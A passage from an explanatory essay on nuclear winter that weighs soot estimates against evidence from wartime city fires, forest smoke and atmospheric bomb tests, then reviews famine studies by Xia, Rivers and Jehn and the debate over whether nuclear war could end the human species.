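| Soot per kg of fuel, after rain | 13 g | 16 g |
| Share of that soot reaching the stratosphere | half | all |
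| Total | 0.5 Tg | 6.5 Tg, which modellers lowered to 5 Tg |

The nuclear war burns less than three times as much land as the fires in Japan did. Scaled up by area alone, the 0.5 Tg from Japan becomes 1.3 Tg, and the 0.25 Tg suggested by the sunlight readings becomes 0.7 Tg. The rest of the 5 Tg depends on assuming that South Asian cities hold more fuel and that more of their smoke rises. Surveys of buildings suggest that the fuel figure is too high, but the smoke could well rise more easily if the bombs fell on a summer morning and lit each whole target at once.

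The war years are therefore weak evidence for estimates below 5 Tg, but they don't rule out 5 Tg. The wartime fires themselves very probably did not put 5 Tg into the stratosphere, because the resulting cooling of 1°C would have been about eight times the normal year-to-year variation in temperature.

### Cold days under forest smoke

Forest fires resemble the fires of a nuclear attack less closely than wartime city fires do. A wildfire usually starts at one or a few points, while a nuclear explosion can ignite tens or hundreds of square kilometres at once, as *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* explains. But forest fire smoke often passes over many weather stations, so meteorologists can measure its effect on temperature much better than they can for the wartime fires.

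Robock (1991), in *Surface cooling due to forest fire smoke*, studied smoke from western Canada in 1981 and 1982, from China and Siberia in 1987, and from Yellowstone National Park in 1988. He used satellite images to locate the smoke as it drifted over the American Midwest and Alaska, then compared the temperatures beneath it with the US National Weather Service's forecasts. Days under the smoke were 1.5 to 7°C colder than forecast, but nights were no colder. He called this a confirmation of "a portion of the nuclear winter theory".

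A later case gave similar results. In June 2015, thick smoke from Canada covered Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the sky over Bismarck, 300 kilometres to the west, stayed fairly clear. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *An evaluation of the impact of aerosol particles on weather forecasts*, found that daytime highs in the upper Midwest were 2 to 5°C lower than forecast. They calculated about 1.5°C of cooling per unit of optical depth by comparing the two cities, but data from more than 400 weather stations suggested a weaker effect of 0.25 to 1°C per unit.

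By the higher figure, 150 Tg of soot, with the optical depth of 1.8 calculated earlier, would cool the ground by less than 3°C, compared with 20 to 30°C in the simulations. But the Canadian smoke lasted only a couple of days, so it is a poor guide to the cold after years under soot, as are the Gulf temperatures of 1991.

Smoke can also turn day into night without causing a lasting winter. In late September 1950, smoke from western Canada darkened nearly all of eastern North America. On 25 September the New York Times reported a drift of smoke 600 miles long, according to *The Great Smoke Pall of 1950 and Other Dark Days*, a review in the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's CMOS Bulletin. Field, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Ice-core evidence of a pyrocumulonimbus wildfire in 1950*, traced the smoke to a single fire. Major cities were as dark as night during the day, and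 the smoke later reached Europe.

Field and colleagues took a spike of nitrate in ice from Mount Logan, in the Yukon, as a sign that the fire had built its own thundercloud, which could have carried some smoke high up. But the smoke people saw over North America was in the lower troposphere, where most forest smoke stays, so it could not last for months as the smoke of 2017 and 2019–20 did.

### Why hundreds of nuclear tests caused no winter

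The largest series of atmospheric nuclear tests took place in 1961 and 1962. *Theory and Observations Model Simulations of the Period 1955-1985*, by Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues, part of an ozone assessment from the late 1980s, lists nine of the biggest explosions in the series. Together they released 237 megatons, about 70% of the total, so the whole series released around 340 megatons.

That is more than three times the energy of the attack on city centres that the TTAPS team thought in 1983 could cause a nuclear winter, and more than 200 times the energy of a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. If the energy of the explosions caused the cooling, the early 1960s should have been bitterly cold.

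But the soot hypothesis depends on what the explosions set on fire, and governments chose test sites with little to burn. Seven of the nine large explosions were Soviet tests in the Arctic, at 75 degrees north, and the other two were American tests in the tropical Pacific. Other tests took place over deserts and coral atolls. The tests produced huge fireballs but burned no cities, so the lack of a winter afterwards is not evidence against the hypothesis. None of the nine large explosions was at the surface, so they also threw up far less dust than an attack on missile silos would.

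Two Russian researchers, K. Y. Kondratyev and G. A. Nikolsky, argued that the nuclear tests did cool the Earth. According to Down To Earth's *N bombs cooled the Earth* (1992), they blamed nitrogen oxides, which they thought had absorbed some of the sunlight that would normally warm the surface. Their claim would be hard to prove from temperatures, because the Agung eruption of 1963 cooled the planet at almost the same time. Even if they were right, smoke would not have caused the cooling.

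### What the tests showed about ozone

The tests provided much better evidence about the ozone layer. A nuclear fireball heats air enough for some of its nitrogen and oxygen to combine into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Isaksen and colleagues assumed that each megaton produced 10^32 molecules of nitric oxide, or about 5,000 tonnes, but thought this figure could be off by a factor of two or more. The clouds from the largest Soviet test reached 42 kilometres, well into the ozone layer.

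In the 1970s, scientists used models of this chemistry to predict the damage from supersonic aircraft and nuclear war, and the tests let them check those models against real measurements. In *The atmospheric nuclear tests of the 1950's and 1960's*, Chang, Duewer and Wuebbles (1979) found that the chemistry used in the mid-1970s implied an ozone loss of 4 to 14% in 1963, more than was easy to reconcile with the observations. Newer chemistry gave smaller losses, which fit the observations better.

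The ozone loss also depended on where the nitric oxide was. Balloons and aircraft had measured strontium-90, a radioactive product of the bombs, after the tests. The ratio of nitric oxide to strontium-90 produced by the bombs was known within a wide margin, so researchers could use the strontium-90 measurements to map the nitric oxide. *Effect of nuclear explosions on stratospheric nitric oxide and ozone* reports that most of the nitric oxide lay low in the stratosphere and far to the north, so the greatest expected loss of ozone was only a few percent.

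Ground measurements are consistent with a loss of that size. *Analysis of total ozone data for the detection of recent trends* (Reinsel, 1981) examined station records from 1958 to 1979 and found that they allowed for a maximum loss of 2 to 4.5% in the Northern Hemisphere. The four models that Isaksen and colleagues compared gave worldwide losses of 1.3 to 4.5%, with nearly all the ozone recovering within five years.

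These numbers overstate the agreement between the models and the measurements. The measured decline began well before the models predicted, and there were too few stations to represent the whole globe. The tests also coincided with a low point in the solar cycle, when the models predict less ozone anyway. *Atmospheric ozone depletion by nuclear weapons testing* (Christie, 1976) reports that satellite data on a single tropical explosion of about a megaton showed little change in ozone, less than the models of the time implied. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that data from past tests could not fully validate any model of the chemistry.

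The tests therefore count against the largest losses predicted in the 1970s, but they can't be used to distinguish a loss of 1% from one of 4%. They are also a poor guide to a war fought today, because the nine large explosions averaged 26 megatons each and today's warheads are much smaller.

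## How many people would starve

The record of fires, eruptions and bomb tests doesn't rule out a war that leaves several teragrams of soot in the stratosphere, and researchers have calculated how different amounts would affect the food supply. In one study, about a quarter of a billion people starve after a small war and more than five billion after a large one. Another study starts from the same large war and failed harvests but finds a way to feed everybody, mainly because it uses different assumptions about how people would respond.

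### Why the length of the season matters

A crop model simulates a plant growing in each square of a map. It uses light, temperature, humidity and rain from a climate model to calculate how much the plant can grow, and moves the plant from sprout to ripe grain as warmth accumulates. Agronomists measure this warmth in degree-days. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds the minimum at which the crop grows.

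Take a grain that needs 1,500 degree-days above 5°C. In a season that averages 17°C, it ripens in

1,500 ÷ (17 − 5) = 125 days.

In a season 3°C colder, it needs

1,500 ÷ (14 − 5) ≈ 167 days.

The numbers are illustrative, but a delay of about six weeks is realistic. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives a delay of about 40 days for wheat in Canterbury, New Zealand, after the same cooling. In Southland, further south, grain might not ripen fully.

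Cold also shortens the growing season, by up to 40 frost-free days in the 5 Tg simulation by Mills and colleagues. A crop that loses almost six weeks may produce no grain, so a harvest can fail completely after a drop in average global temperature that sounds mild.

In *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (2020), Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used six crop models to study a 5 Tg war. Using six reduces the risk that the result depends on how one model handles cold. They assumed the world would be 1.8°C colder, with 8% less rain and snow, for at least five years. By the fifth year, 13% less maize and wheat was available worldwide, and more than 20% less in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

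A team at Pennsylvania State University later tested maize with another model, called Cycles, which tracks carbon and nitrogen through the soil, the plant and the air. According to PreventionWeb, they simulated 38,572 locations. ScienceBlog reports that the world's simulated maize harvest fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg. Ultraviolet light could reduce the harvest by another 7%, and yields took 7 to 12 years to recover.

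### From harvests to deaths

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues, including Robock, Toon and Jägermeyr, extended the calculation to estimate how many people would lack food. They simulated the weather for six amounts of soot and fed the results into one crop model, which covered maize, rice, soya beans and spring wheat, and one model of sea fishing. They assumed that other crops would lose as much as these four.

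Calories from the four crops fell by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, and by up to 50% with 47 Tg. With 150 Tg, they were about 90% lower in the third and fourth years. Even a 7% loss would be the largest since records began in 1961. Fish catches fell less than harvests, but wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories, so heavier fishing could not fill the gap.

Livestock matter more, because they eat a lot of grain that people could eat. Xia's team modeled three responses. In the first, farmers keep their animals as usual. In the second, they give up livestock after the first year, and people eat half the grain that the animals would have had. In the third, people eat half the feed grain and a smaller number of animals eat the rest. The third response feeds more people than the second, because the other half of the grain still becomes milk and meat.

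The study also assumed that international food trade would stop because, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains, countries would choose to feed people within their own borders. It assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year and that farmers would keep planting the same crops on the same land. Within each country, though, it assumed that food would be distributed ideally, with as many people as possible getting 1,911 kilocalories a day (the "calories" on food labels), enough to stay active while underweight, and everyone else getting nothing.

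The results below assume the response that splits the feed grain and a population of 6.7 billion, roughly that of 2010. They are for the second year after the war.

| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in the world's food calories | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million (14%) |
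| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion (21%) |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion (31%) |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion (37%) |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion (80%) |

If households also stopped wasting food, the last figure would drop only to 5.1 billion.

In the 5 Tg scenario, which models the smallest war, 255 million people starve even though the world has 14% more food for people than in 2010. The extra food is grain that would otherwise have fed livestock. People starve because countries stop trading food. Xia's team calculated that if food trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, countries' own food could have supported only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food.

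Sharing would help much less after the largest war. In 2010, 2,855 kilocalories of food were available per person per day, and households wasted about a fifth of it. With 77% less food, an equal share would be

2,855 × 0.8 × 0.23 ≈ 525 kilocalories a day.

Nobody can live on that for long. If the same food were shared out at 1,911 kilocalories a day each, it would support a little over a quarter of the world's people, compared with a fifth if no food crossed borders.

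How much food a country lost would depend heavily on its latitude. With 16 Tg of soot, and feed grain split between people and livestock, India's food supply would hardly change, while Russia would lose 56% of its calories. The United States would have no net loss, but only because it has so much animal feed to divert to people.

The study's best-known claim about South Asia, that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, comes from the 37 and 47 Tg cases. Those cases require 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, a yield far above estimates for Pakistan's existing weapons. The 5 and 16 Tg cases are closer to today's arsenals and leave between 250 million and almost 1 billion people without food.

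### The same winter with rationing and new foods

In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) used Xia's crop losses for the 150 Tg case to estimate how many people the world could feed if governments and farmers adapted. Most of the team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies food supplies after catastrophes.

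The program calculates, month by month over ten years, when people should eat each kind of food, store it or feed it to animals so that they have as much to eat as possible in the hungriest month. The result is the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in that month if everyone else got nothing.

| Measures, each added to those above | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
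| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; most feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People always fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The two studies give similar results if nobody adapts. Rivers and colleagues compare their 15% with 19% from Xia's team under similar assumptions. The harvests are the same, so the more hopeful results from Rivers and colleagues come from adaptation.

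"Resilient foods" are foods that depend less on today's climate. Farmers in the tropics would switch to potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed, and coastal countries would farm seaweed. Paper mills would turn plant fibre into sugar, and factories would make single-cell protein by growing bacteria on natural gas. Builders would cover 190 million hectares of cropland, about the area of Mexico, with simple plastic greenhouses.

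Moving crops is the least exotic of these measures and does a large part of the work. The team represented it by raising the surviving share of the normal harvest to the power of 0.8, so that in the coldest year

0.11^0.8 ≈ 0.17.

A harvest of 11% of normal becomes 17%. If trade continued, this would add about 350 kilocalories per person per day, or 17 of the 40 percentage points between 69% and 109%.

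Losing seaweed alone would use up the surplus in the 109%, because it would supply close to 10% of people's calories. Every day, seaweed farms would have to expand by 2,100 square kilometres and use about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope, roughly 300 times the world's rope production in 2016. The team's example of fast growth is the South China Sea, where seaweed farms took 11 years to grow from almost nothing to 15 square kilometres, and the plan would need 140 times that area every day.

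Rationing and changing crops have better precedents. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands shifted quickly from livestock and cash crops to staples. Rationing in Britain even improved the diet of the poorest people. But these farmers had normal sunshine, and Britain was still importing meat.

Without trade, the full programme would still leave 32% of people unfed, or about 2.5 billion of the 2020 population. In the simulation, Nigeria, for example, runs short of food within six months, before most of the new foods are ready, because its harvest comes late and its stores are small. Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case and leave out conflict, migration, hoarding and economic collapse.

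*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could live on such foods. A diet of them appears to prevent deficiencies, though people in poor countries might not get enough without aid. Most of these foods have not been tested at anything near the necessary scale. A review by García Martínez and colleagues, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025), includes a research agenda of more than 100 proposals.

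### Whether food would still cross borders

Xia's team assumed that all food trade would stop, while Rivers and colleagues modeled a trading world as a single country that shares its food perfectly. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, examined what might happen between these extremes. Xia helped write that paper, as did two researchers who worked on the Rivers study, so the disagreement over famine is not between separate groups.

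They built a network of countries linked by their 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, then cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. If a country's wheat yield fell by 30%, each of its customers received 30% less wheat from it.

With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost between 50 and 100% of their imports, because the cold hits the main exporters hardest. Canada, the United States and Russia stopped being major wheat suppliers, leaving only Australia. Rice imports fell less, typically by 30 to 50%, because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm. Removing the countries that fought the war made little further difference. Some countries lost half of their maize imports with only 5 Tg, and with 150 Tg imports almost ceased for most countries.

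A cut in exports proportional to the harvest loss is probably too small. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022 in response to far smaller shocks, and a country that had lost a third of its wheat might well export none. On the other hand, the model cannot create new trade links, so a country with spare seaweed or potatoes couldn't sell them to a new customer. The best results in the Rivers study depend on that kind of trade.

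Jehn's results suggest that full trade on today's pattern would be very unlikely after a large war. They don't rule out governments setting up new arrangements, but *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system*, which Jehn wrote for the UN panel in 2026, says there are no clear ideas for how to keep trade and cooperation going after a nuclear war.

### Fertiliser, fuel and dim light

Both famine studies leave out the harvests that could be lost if a war destroyed the factories and power grids that supply farms with fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen if those supplies stopped worldwide. They separated the first year, when farmers could use remaining stocks, from later years, when the stocks were gone. According to Jehn's paper for the UN panel, such shortages could reduce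 production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold.

The title of another study, *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, gives its main finding, and many of those areas also export food. Losses from cold and from input shortages don't simply add up, because a field too cold for wheat has no harvest left to lose. When Jehn and colleagues combined the two in their 37 Tg case, many countries lost 70 to 100% of their imports, less than the sum of the separate effects. The shortages would do the most extra damage where crops could still grow, including the tropical farms that receive the world's fertiliser in Rivers and colleagues' analysis.

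In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) were the first to check crop models against plants grown in light as weak as that of a severe nuclear winter. They grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in climate-controlled chambers.

In the chamber that simulated the tropics, at 18 to 20°C and about a tenth of full midday sunlight, all three crops produced usable harvests. Wheat gave 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. In a chamber that simulated a temperate region, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still gather 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would collect much less from the flattened plants. Wheat grown in brighter light did not collapse, and canola stayed upright in both.

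The experiment partly supports both famine studies. Moving crops to the tropics looks workable, but the models may overestimate how much grain temperate countries could still harvest, because none of them includes collapsing stems. The experiment was also tiny, with tropical wheat yields coming from six pots and the tropical figures for potatoes and canola from one pot each.

### Why these are not forecasts

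Each of these numbers is an estimate of how many people the remaining food would support if a war produced a given amount of soot and people behaved in a given way. A forecast would also need the probability of the war, of that much soot and of that behaviour. Xia told Scientific American that the study relies on many assumptions and simplifications.

Even if its assumptions about trade are right, the 5.3 billion estimate could be too high or too low. Xia's team may have overestimated deaths by not subtracting the people killed by the bombs, who would need no food, and by not letting farmers change crops. They may have underestimated deaths by leaving out fallout, lost fuel and fertiliser, damage to pollinators and killing frosts, and by assuming that farmers would always have enough water for irrigation. They also assumed that food would go to the largest number of people it could keep alive,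 which would not happen in practice. If people shared it more evenly, more of them would go hungry and more might die.

The toll also depends on the earlier dispute about soot. If early rain left only the 0.8 Tg of the Los Alamos study, instead of the 3.6 Tg in the simulation by Mills and colleagues, and crop losses shrank in proportion, the 7% would become

7% × 0.8 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.6%.

Global harvests have fallen short by a few percent in the past century without causing a worldwide famine. If a nuclear war produced only enough soot to cause a shortfall of that size, panic and export bans could still cause hunger, but the smaller harvest alone probably would not.

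In the notice for Toon's 2026 lecture, CISAC says that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. The ratio in Xia's six cases is between 9 and 18. CISAC's figure is a fair summary of what the models give when trade stops and farmers don't adapt, but it wouldn't necessarily hold in every nuclear war.

### When one system brings down another

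Rivers and colleagues assume that banks, ports, power stations and water pipes keep working. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, published in October 2026, Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, argues that they might fail. Modern supplies of food, water, energy and money depend closely on one another, and their operators have built them for efficiency, with little in reserve. Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could therefore raise food prices sharply and shut down water and power systems far from the explosions, overwhelming governments when people most needed them.

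Researchers have begun to study individual links in such a chain. According to Jehn's paper for the UN panel, Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much deeper the ground would freeze after a nuclear war and found that frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Jehn also infers, from a comparison of sea-ice simulations with the locations of important ports, that ice would close several of them.

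These failures would do the most harm to the most optimistic plans, which rely on paper mills and protein factories that need power, water and gas, and on surplus food shipped from the tropics. The failures could also push deaths above the totals from Xia's team, which assumed that each country could still move food to as many people as it could support. But Jehn cites separate work suggesting that water systems could keep running through the frost if their operators took enough precautions.

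## Could nuclear war end the human species? The two positions

The worst famine estimate has 5.3 billion people short of food, which leaves more than a billion who can still eat. To kill them as well, a war would have to do harm beyond the crop losses that the models project. People have argued since the early 1980s about whether nuclear war could end the human species, and they have often meant different things by that claim.

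### Certain, likely or not ruled out

Lord Mountbatten, a former head of the British armed forces, said in 1979 that a nuclear war would leave no survivors. The peace activist Brian Martin collected this and similar statements in *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982) to dispute them. In September 2025, the new UN panel on the effects of nuclear war chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, as a deputy chair. He hoped the panel would show through science that such a war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The panel was holding its first meeting, so this was his own expectation, not a finding.

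Scientists writing in journals have usually claimed much less. Ehrlich and colleagues (1983), in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov took a position between the two, writing that an all-out war would destroy the species "with a certain degree of probability". Sagan quoted that passage at the start of his *Foreign Affairs* essay.

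The CISAC notice for Toon's October 2026 lecture says that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could be "approaching the population of the planet". That would be an unprecedented death toll, but Toon's wording is easy to misread as a prediction that everyone would die.

A risk that nobody can exclude might be one in ten or one in a billion, so evidence that some people would probably survive refutes Mountbatten and Tomonaga but not Ehrlich.

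### Schell's argument from uncertainty

Jonathan Schell, a writer for the *New Yorker*, made the best-known case that extinction is possible. In *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell 1982), he complained that political leaders spoke of ruined nations, the end of civilisation and the end of mankind as if these were the same thing. He wrote before anyone had modelled a nuclear winter. Relying largely on a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report, he expected dust and smoke to cool the Earth by only about 1°F (0.6°C), with perhaps another degree from damage to the ozone layer.

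His case rested on the number of things that would go wrong at once, including ozone loss, fallout, damage to plankton and crops, and epidemics. It has four premises:

1. The living world is a single system, so damage to one part spreads to others.
2. A full-scale war would damage many parts of it suddenly.
3. Nobody understands the system well enough to predict the combined effect.
4. The geological record suggests that sudden ecological collapse is possible and can wipe out huge numbers of species.

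Schell concluded that a full-scale war could cause human extinction, but he called it a misrepresentation to say that it certainly would. He accepted that there were substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely: governments might hold back some weapons, the damage to the ozone layer might be moderate, or nature might prove resilient. *The End of the Future*, in the London Review of Books, reported his view fairly, as being that such a war could "conceivably" kill everyone. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, overstated it by crediting Schell with claiming a "good chance" of extinction.

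The premises support the possibility of extinction but don't show how likely it is. Scientists' limited knowledge could equally be a reason to distrust any forecast that the damage would reach everyone.

### What nuclear winter added

In April 1983 about 40 biologists met to consider the TTAPS forecast of cold and darkness. Ehrlich and 19 co-authors published the group's conclusions, and Sagan repeated them in *Foreign Affairs*. The argument for possible extinction now had a mechanism:

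1. Cold, darkness and radiation last for months and reach the Southern Hemisphere as well as the Northern.
2. Farming fails over most of the world.
3. People turn to wild plants, game and fish, but these are dying too.
4. The separate harms make one another worse.
5. No group anywhere finds enough food to last until conditions improve.

For the largest wars, modern climate and crop models support much of the first two premises.

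Sagan gave some evidence for the third. Two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures vary little and sudden cold would do the most harm. Darkness could also stop plankton from growing and so starve the fish that depend on it, probably for at least a year. As an example of the fourth, Sagan (1986) wrote in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* that birds are more vulnerable than insects to cold, darkness and radiation. With fewer birds to eat them, disease-carrying insects would multiply among people with weakened immune systems and no working hospitals.

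Nobody has tested the fourth premise properly. Sagan acknowledged that there were no experiments on cold, darkness, poisonous smoke, radiation and ultraviolet light together, even in an aquarium. Blouin's team has since grown crops in cold, dim chambers, but without the smoke, radiation or ultraviolet light.

Sagan's own figures show how much depends on the third and fourth premises. He took them from a large international study of the mid-1980s, which estimated how many people the planet could feed. If every country had to live on its own subsistence farming, without imported fuel or fertiliser, the planet could feed about a tenth of the population, or some hundreds of millions. If everyone had to hunt and gather in undamaged countryside, it could feed about 1%, or 50 million. For the species to end, therefore, wild food would have to fail almost everywhere, as well as all farming. Sagan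 did not say that it would, and he called the biologists "properly cautious" for claiming only that extinction was possible.

Later models have both weakened and strengthened the first premise. In the main TTAPS case, daylight fell close to the level at which many plants can barely survive, and in the worst case only 0.1% of it remained, too little for any photosynthesis. In newer simulations with 150 Tg of soot, about a third of the light gets through, but the cold lasts about a decade instead of the few years that Sagan expected. Stored food is therefore more likely to run out before harvests return, though plants are less likely to die of darkness than he feared.

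### Who would be left

Martin estimated that a major nuclear war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly. Famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more, which would still leave about 4 billion people alive, or nine-tenths of humanity. He reasoned that blast, heat and early fallout would kill people mainly in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. He thought the worldwide effects would be too weak or too slow to kill most people elsewhere, and that Africa, Latin America, India and Australasia would be largely unharmed unless attacked.

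He also examined the popular claim of "overkill", that the world's arsenals could kill everyone several times over. It scales up from Hiroshima, where roughly ten people died for every ton of explosive power. At that rate, a war of 6,500 megatons would kill

6.5 × 10^9 tons × 10 people per ton = 65 billion people,

more than 12 times the population of the time. But a bomb cannot kill people who aren't there. As Martin pointed out, a bomb a thousand times as powerful would have killed at most the 250,000 or so people in Hiroshima, and the overkill method gives 130 million.

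Later research has undermined his estimate of the worldwide effects. He had read Crutzen and Birks, and in *The global health effects of nuclear war* (Martin 1982) he accepted that smoke might cut sunlight by 90% or more across the middle of the Northern Hemisphere for a few months. But he expected any starvation to be mainly in the bombed regions, and changes in climate to take years or decades. In Xia's study of a war between the United States and Russia, nearly all the people without food live outside those two countries. If that study is right, fewer than nine-tenths of humanity would survive such a war.

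Martin's conclusion about extinction has lasted better than his death toll. Xia's team, which included Robock and Toon, found enough food in the second year for about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people. Even if all 360 million killed by the bombs came from that group, about a billion would remain. Even the bleakest case from Rivers and colleagues leaves food for 15% of people, or about 1.2 billion. The gap between those results and extinction is enormous:

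| Share of 8 billion people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Arithmetic alone can't prove that some people would survive, because deaths are not independent. If the same shortage reached every remaining group, it could kill them all. The famine models are little help at that point, since they assume that countries still exist and distribute food. And 800,000 people scattered in small bands would be much worse off than the same number in one farming region, so the survivors' future would depend on where they were and what they knew how to do.

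Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on the 2007 simulation, is one of the few modellers to have estimated the chance that a nuclear war would leave no survivors. In an interview with Carl Shulman, who studies threats to humanity, he put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a war that produced 150 Tg of soot (*Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012)).

Oman based this on the prehistoric eruption of Toba. He thought its effect on the climate might have been about as large and long-lasting as that of a nuclear winter, and early humans survived it, though perhaps in greatly reduced numbers. A nuclear war would probably put most of its soot over the Northern Hemisphere, so he treated the Southern Hemisphere as decisive. He gave the north a 20 to 30% chance of conditions materially worse than after Toba, and the south a 1 to 5% chance. Survivors would live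 on fish and less productive farming, with little fuel or fertiliser. He assumed that 1,000 to 5,000 survivors would be enough to keep the species going. Two colleagues he consulted called the probability of extinction "very close to 0" and "very low".

Oman himself pointed out a serious weakness in the comparison. Later research suggested that Toba cooled the planet less than his team had assumed. If a smaller shock nearly wiped out early humans, a nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than he had calculated. The comparison is also biased, because we could only be here to make it if our ancestors had survived every past eruption, however poor their chances were.

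Other writers also think humanity would probably survive. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, puts the chance of extinction below 1% even if the major powers use their complete arsenals. According to Shortform's *The Threat of Nuclear War Has Us on the Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks billions might starve but extinction is unlikely, because people could plant cold-tolerant crops or farm algae.

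Shulman agreed with Ladish about today's arsenals but warned that much larger ones could raise the odds. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, gives about $20 million as the cost of an additional American warhead, at a time when the country spent over $700 billion a year on its armed forces. A single year's budget would pay for

$700 billion ÷ $20 million = 35,000 warheads,

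not counting the missiles to carry them. Oman had told him in 2012 that the danger would grow more slowly than the number of warheads, since there are only so many cities to burn. He thought it would matter more how far the war involved the Southern Hemisphere.

The physicist Max Tegmark takes a position compatible with both sides. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he argues that the uncertainty about smoke leaves no basis for guaranteeing "the survival of most humans". He expects some people to escape hunger, cold and disease, but only a small fraction.

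### Martin's quarrel with the peace movement

Martin also tried to explain why so many people believed that nuclear war would cause human extinction. He suggested that some activists exaggerated to shock others into action, while other people could excuse doing nothing by supposing that nothing would be left to save. He thought white Westerners also tended to mistake the end of their own societies for the end of the world. He thought the belief did harm because it discouraged people from planning for a smaller war or for the repression that might follow one.

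Barrie Pittock, an Australian atmospheric scientist, objected to Martin's tone in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984). He complained that phrases like "doomsday beliefs" lumped together many different positions that thoughtful people held. The complaint is fair, since Schell and Ehrlich had claimed far less than Mountbatten. Martin answered that scientific facts could not settle the political question, because people with different values would draw different conclusions from them. Neither point affects the probability of extinction.

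### The asteroid and the dinosaurs

An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide hit the Earth 66 million years ago, and about 75% of known species died out. The impact's environmental effects were "physically similar, but more extreme" than those of a nuclear war, according to the notice for Toon's lecture. Sagan thought something like a nuclear winter had probably caused those extinctions.

When Charles Bardeen, Toon and two colleagues simulated the aftermath of the impact in 2017, they used 15,000 Tg of soot, the amount estimated from deposits from that time. That is a hundred times as much as in the largest standard case for a nuclear war.

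The difference in darkness is even greater. In Bardeen's simulation almost no sunlight reached the ground for over a year, so plants could not photosynthesise. The simple method used earlier for 150 Tg gives an idea of how much soot a war would need to do the same. Reducing direct sunlight to 0.1% takes an optical depth of about 6.9, so the soot required is

6.9 ÷ 6 m²/g × 5.1 × 10^14 m² ≈ 5.9 × 10^14 g, or about 590 Tg.

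The true figure would be higher, because this calculation leaves out scattered light. At 16 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, cities would have to burn about 37,000 Tg of material to produce that much soot, more than three times the total in Toon's inventory of the developed world.

The impact also did its damage faster. Debris falling back through the air probably started fires across much of the world within hours. In a nuclear war, the smoke would take weeks to reach the Southern Hemisphere, and the greatest cold would come two to three years later. Distant countries would have some time to slaughter livestock, ration grain and change their crops.

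The comparison with the asteroid is less reassuring about duration. Sagan estimated that the asteroid's dust would fall out in one or two years, but in the 150 Tg simulations, more than a third of the soot is still aloft after three and a half years.

It is also hard to infer the fate of one species from the death of three-quarters of all species. Hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived the impact, and adult humans are heavier than that. But unlike the dinosaurs, humans can store grain, fish from boats and carry seed to warmer valleys, and probably few of the lost species lived on as many continents. The impact proves that blocking the sun can destroy species all over the world. But a nuclear war would produce a hundredth of the soot and let a third of the sunlight through, so the impact gives little reason to expect that humans would die out.

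### The odds people have given

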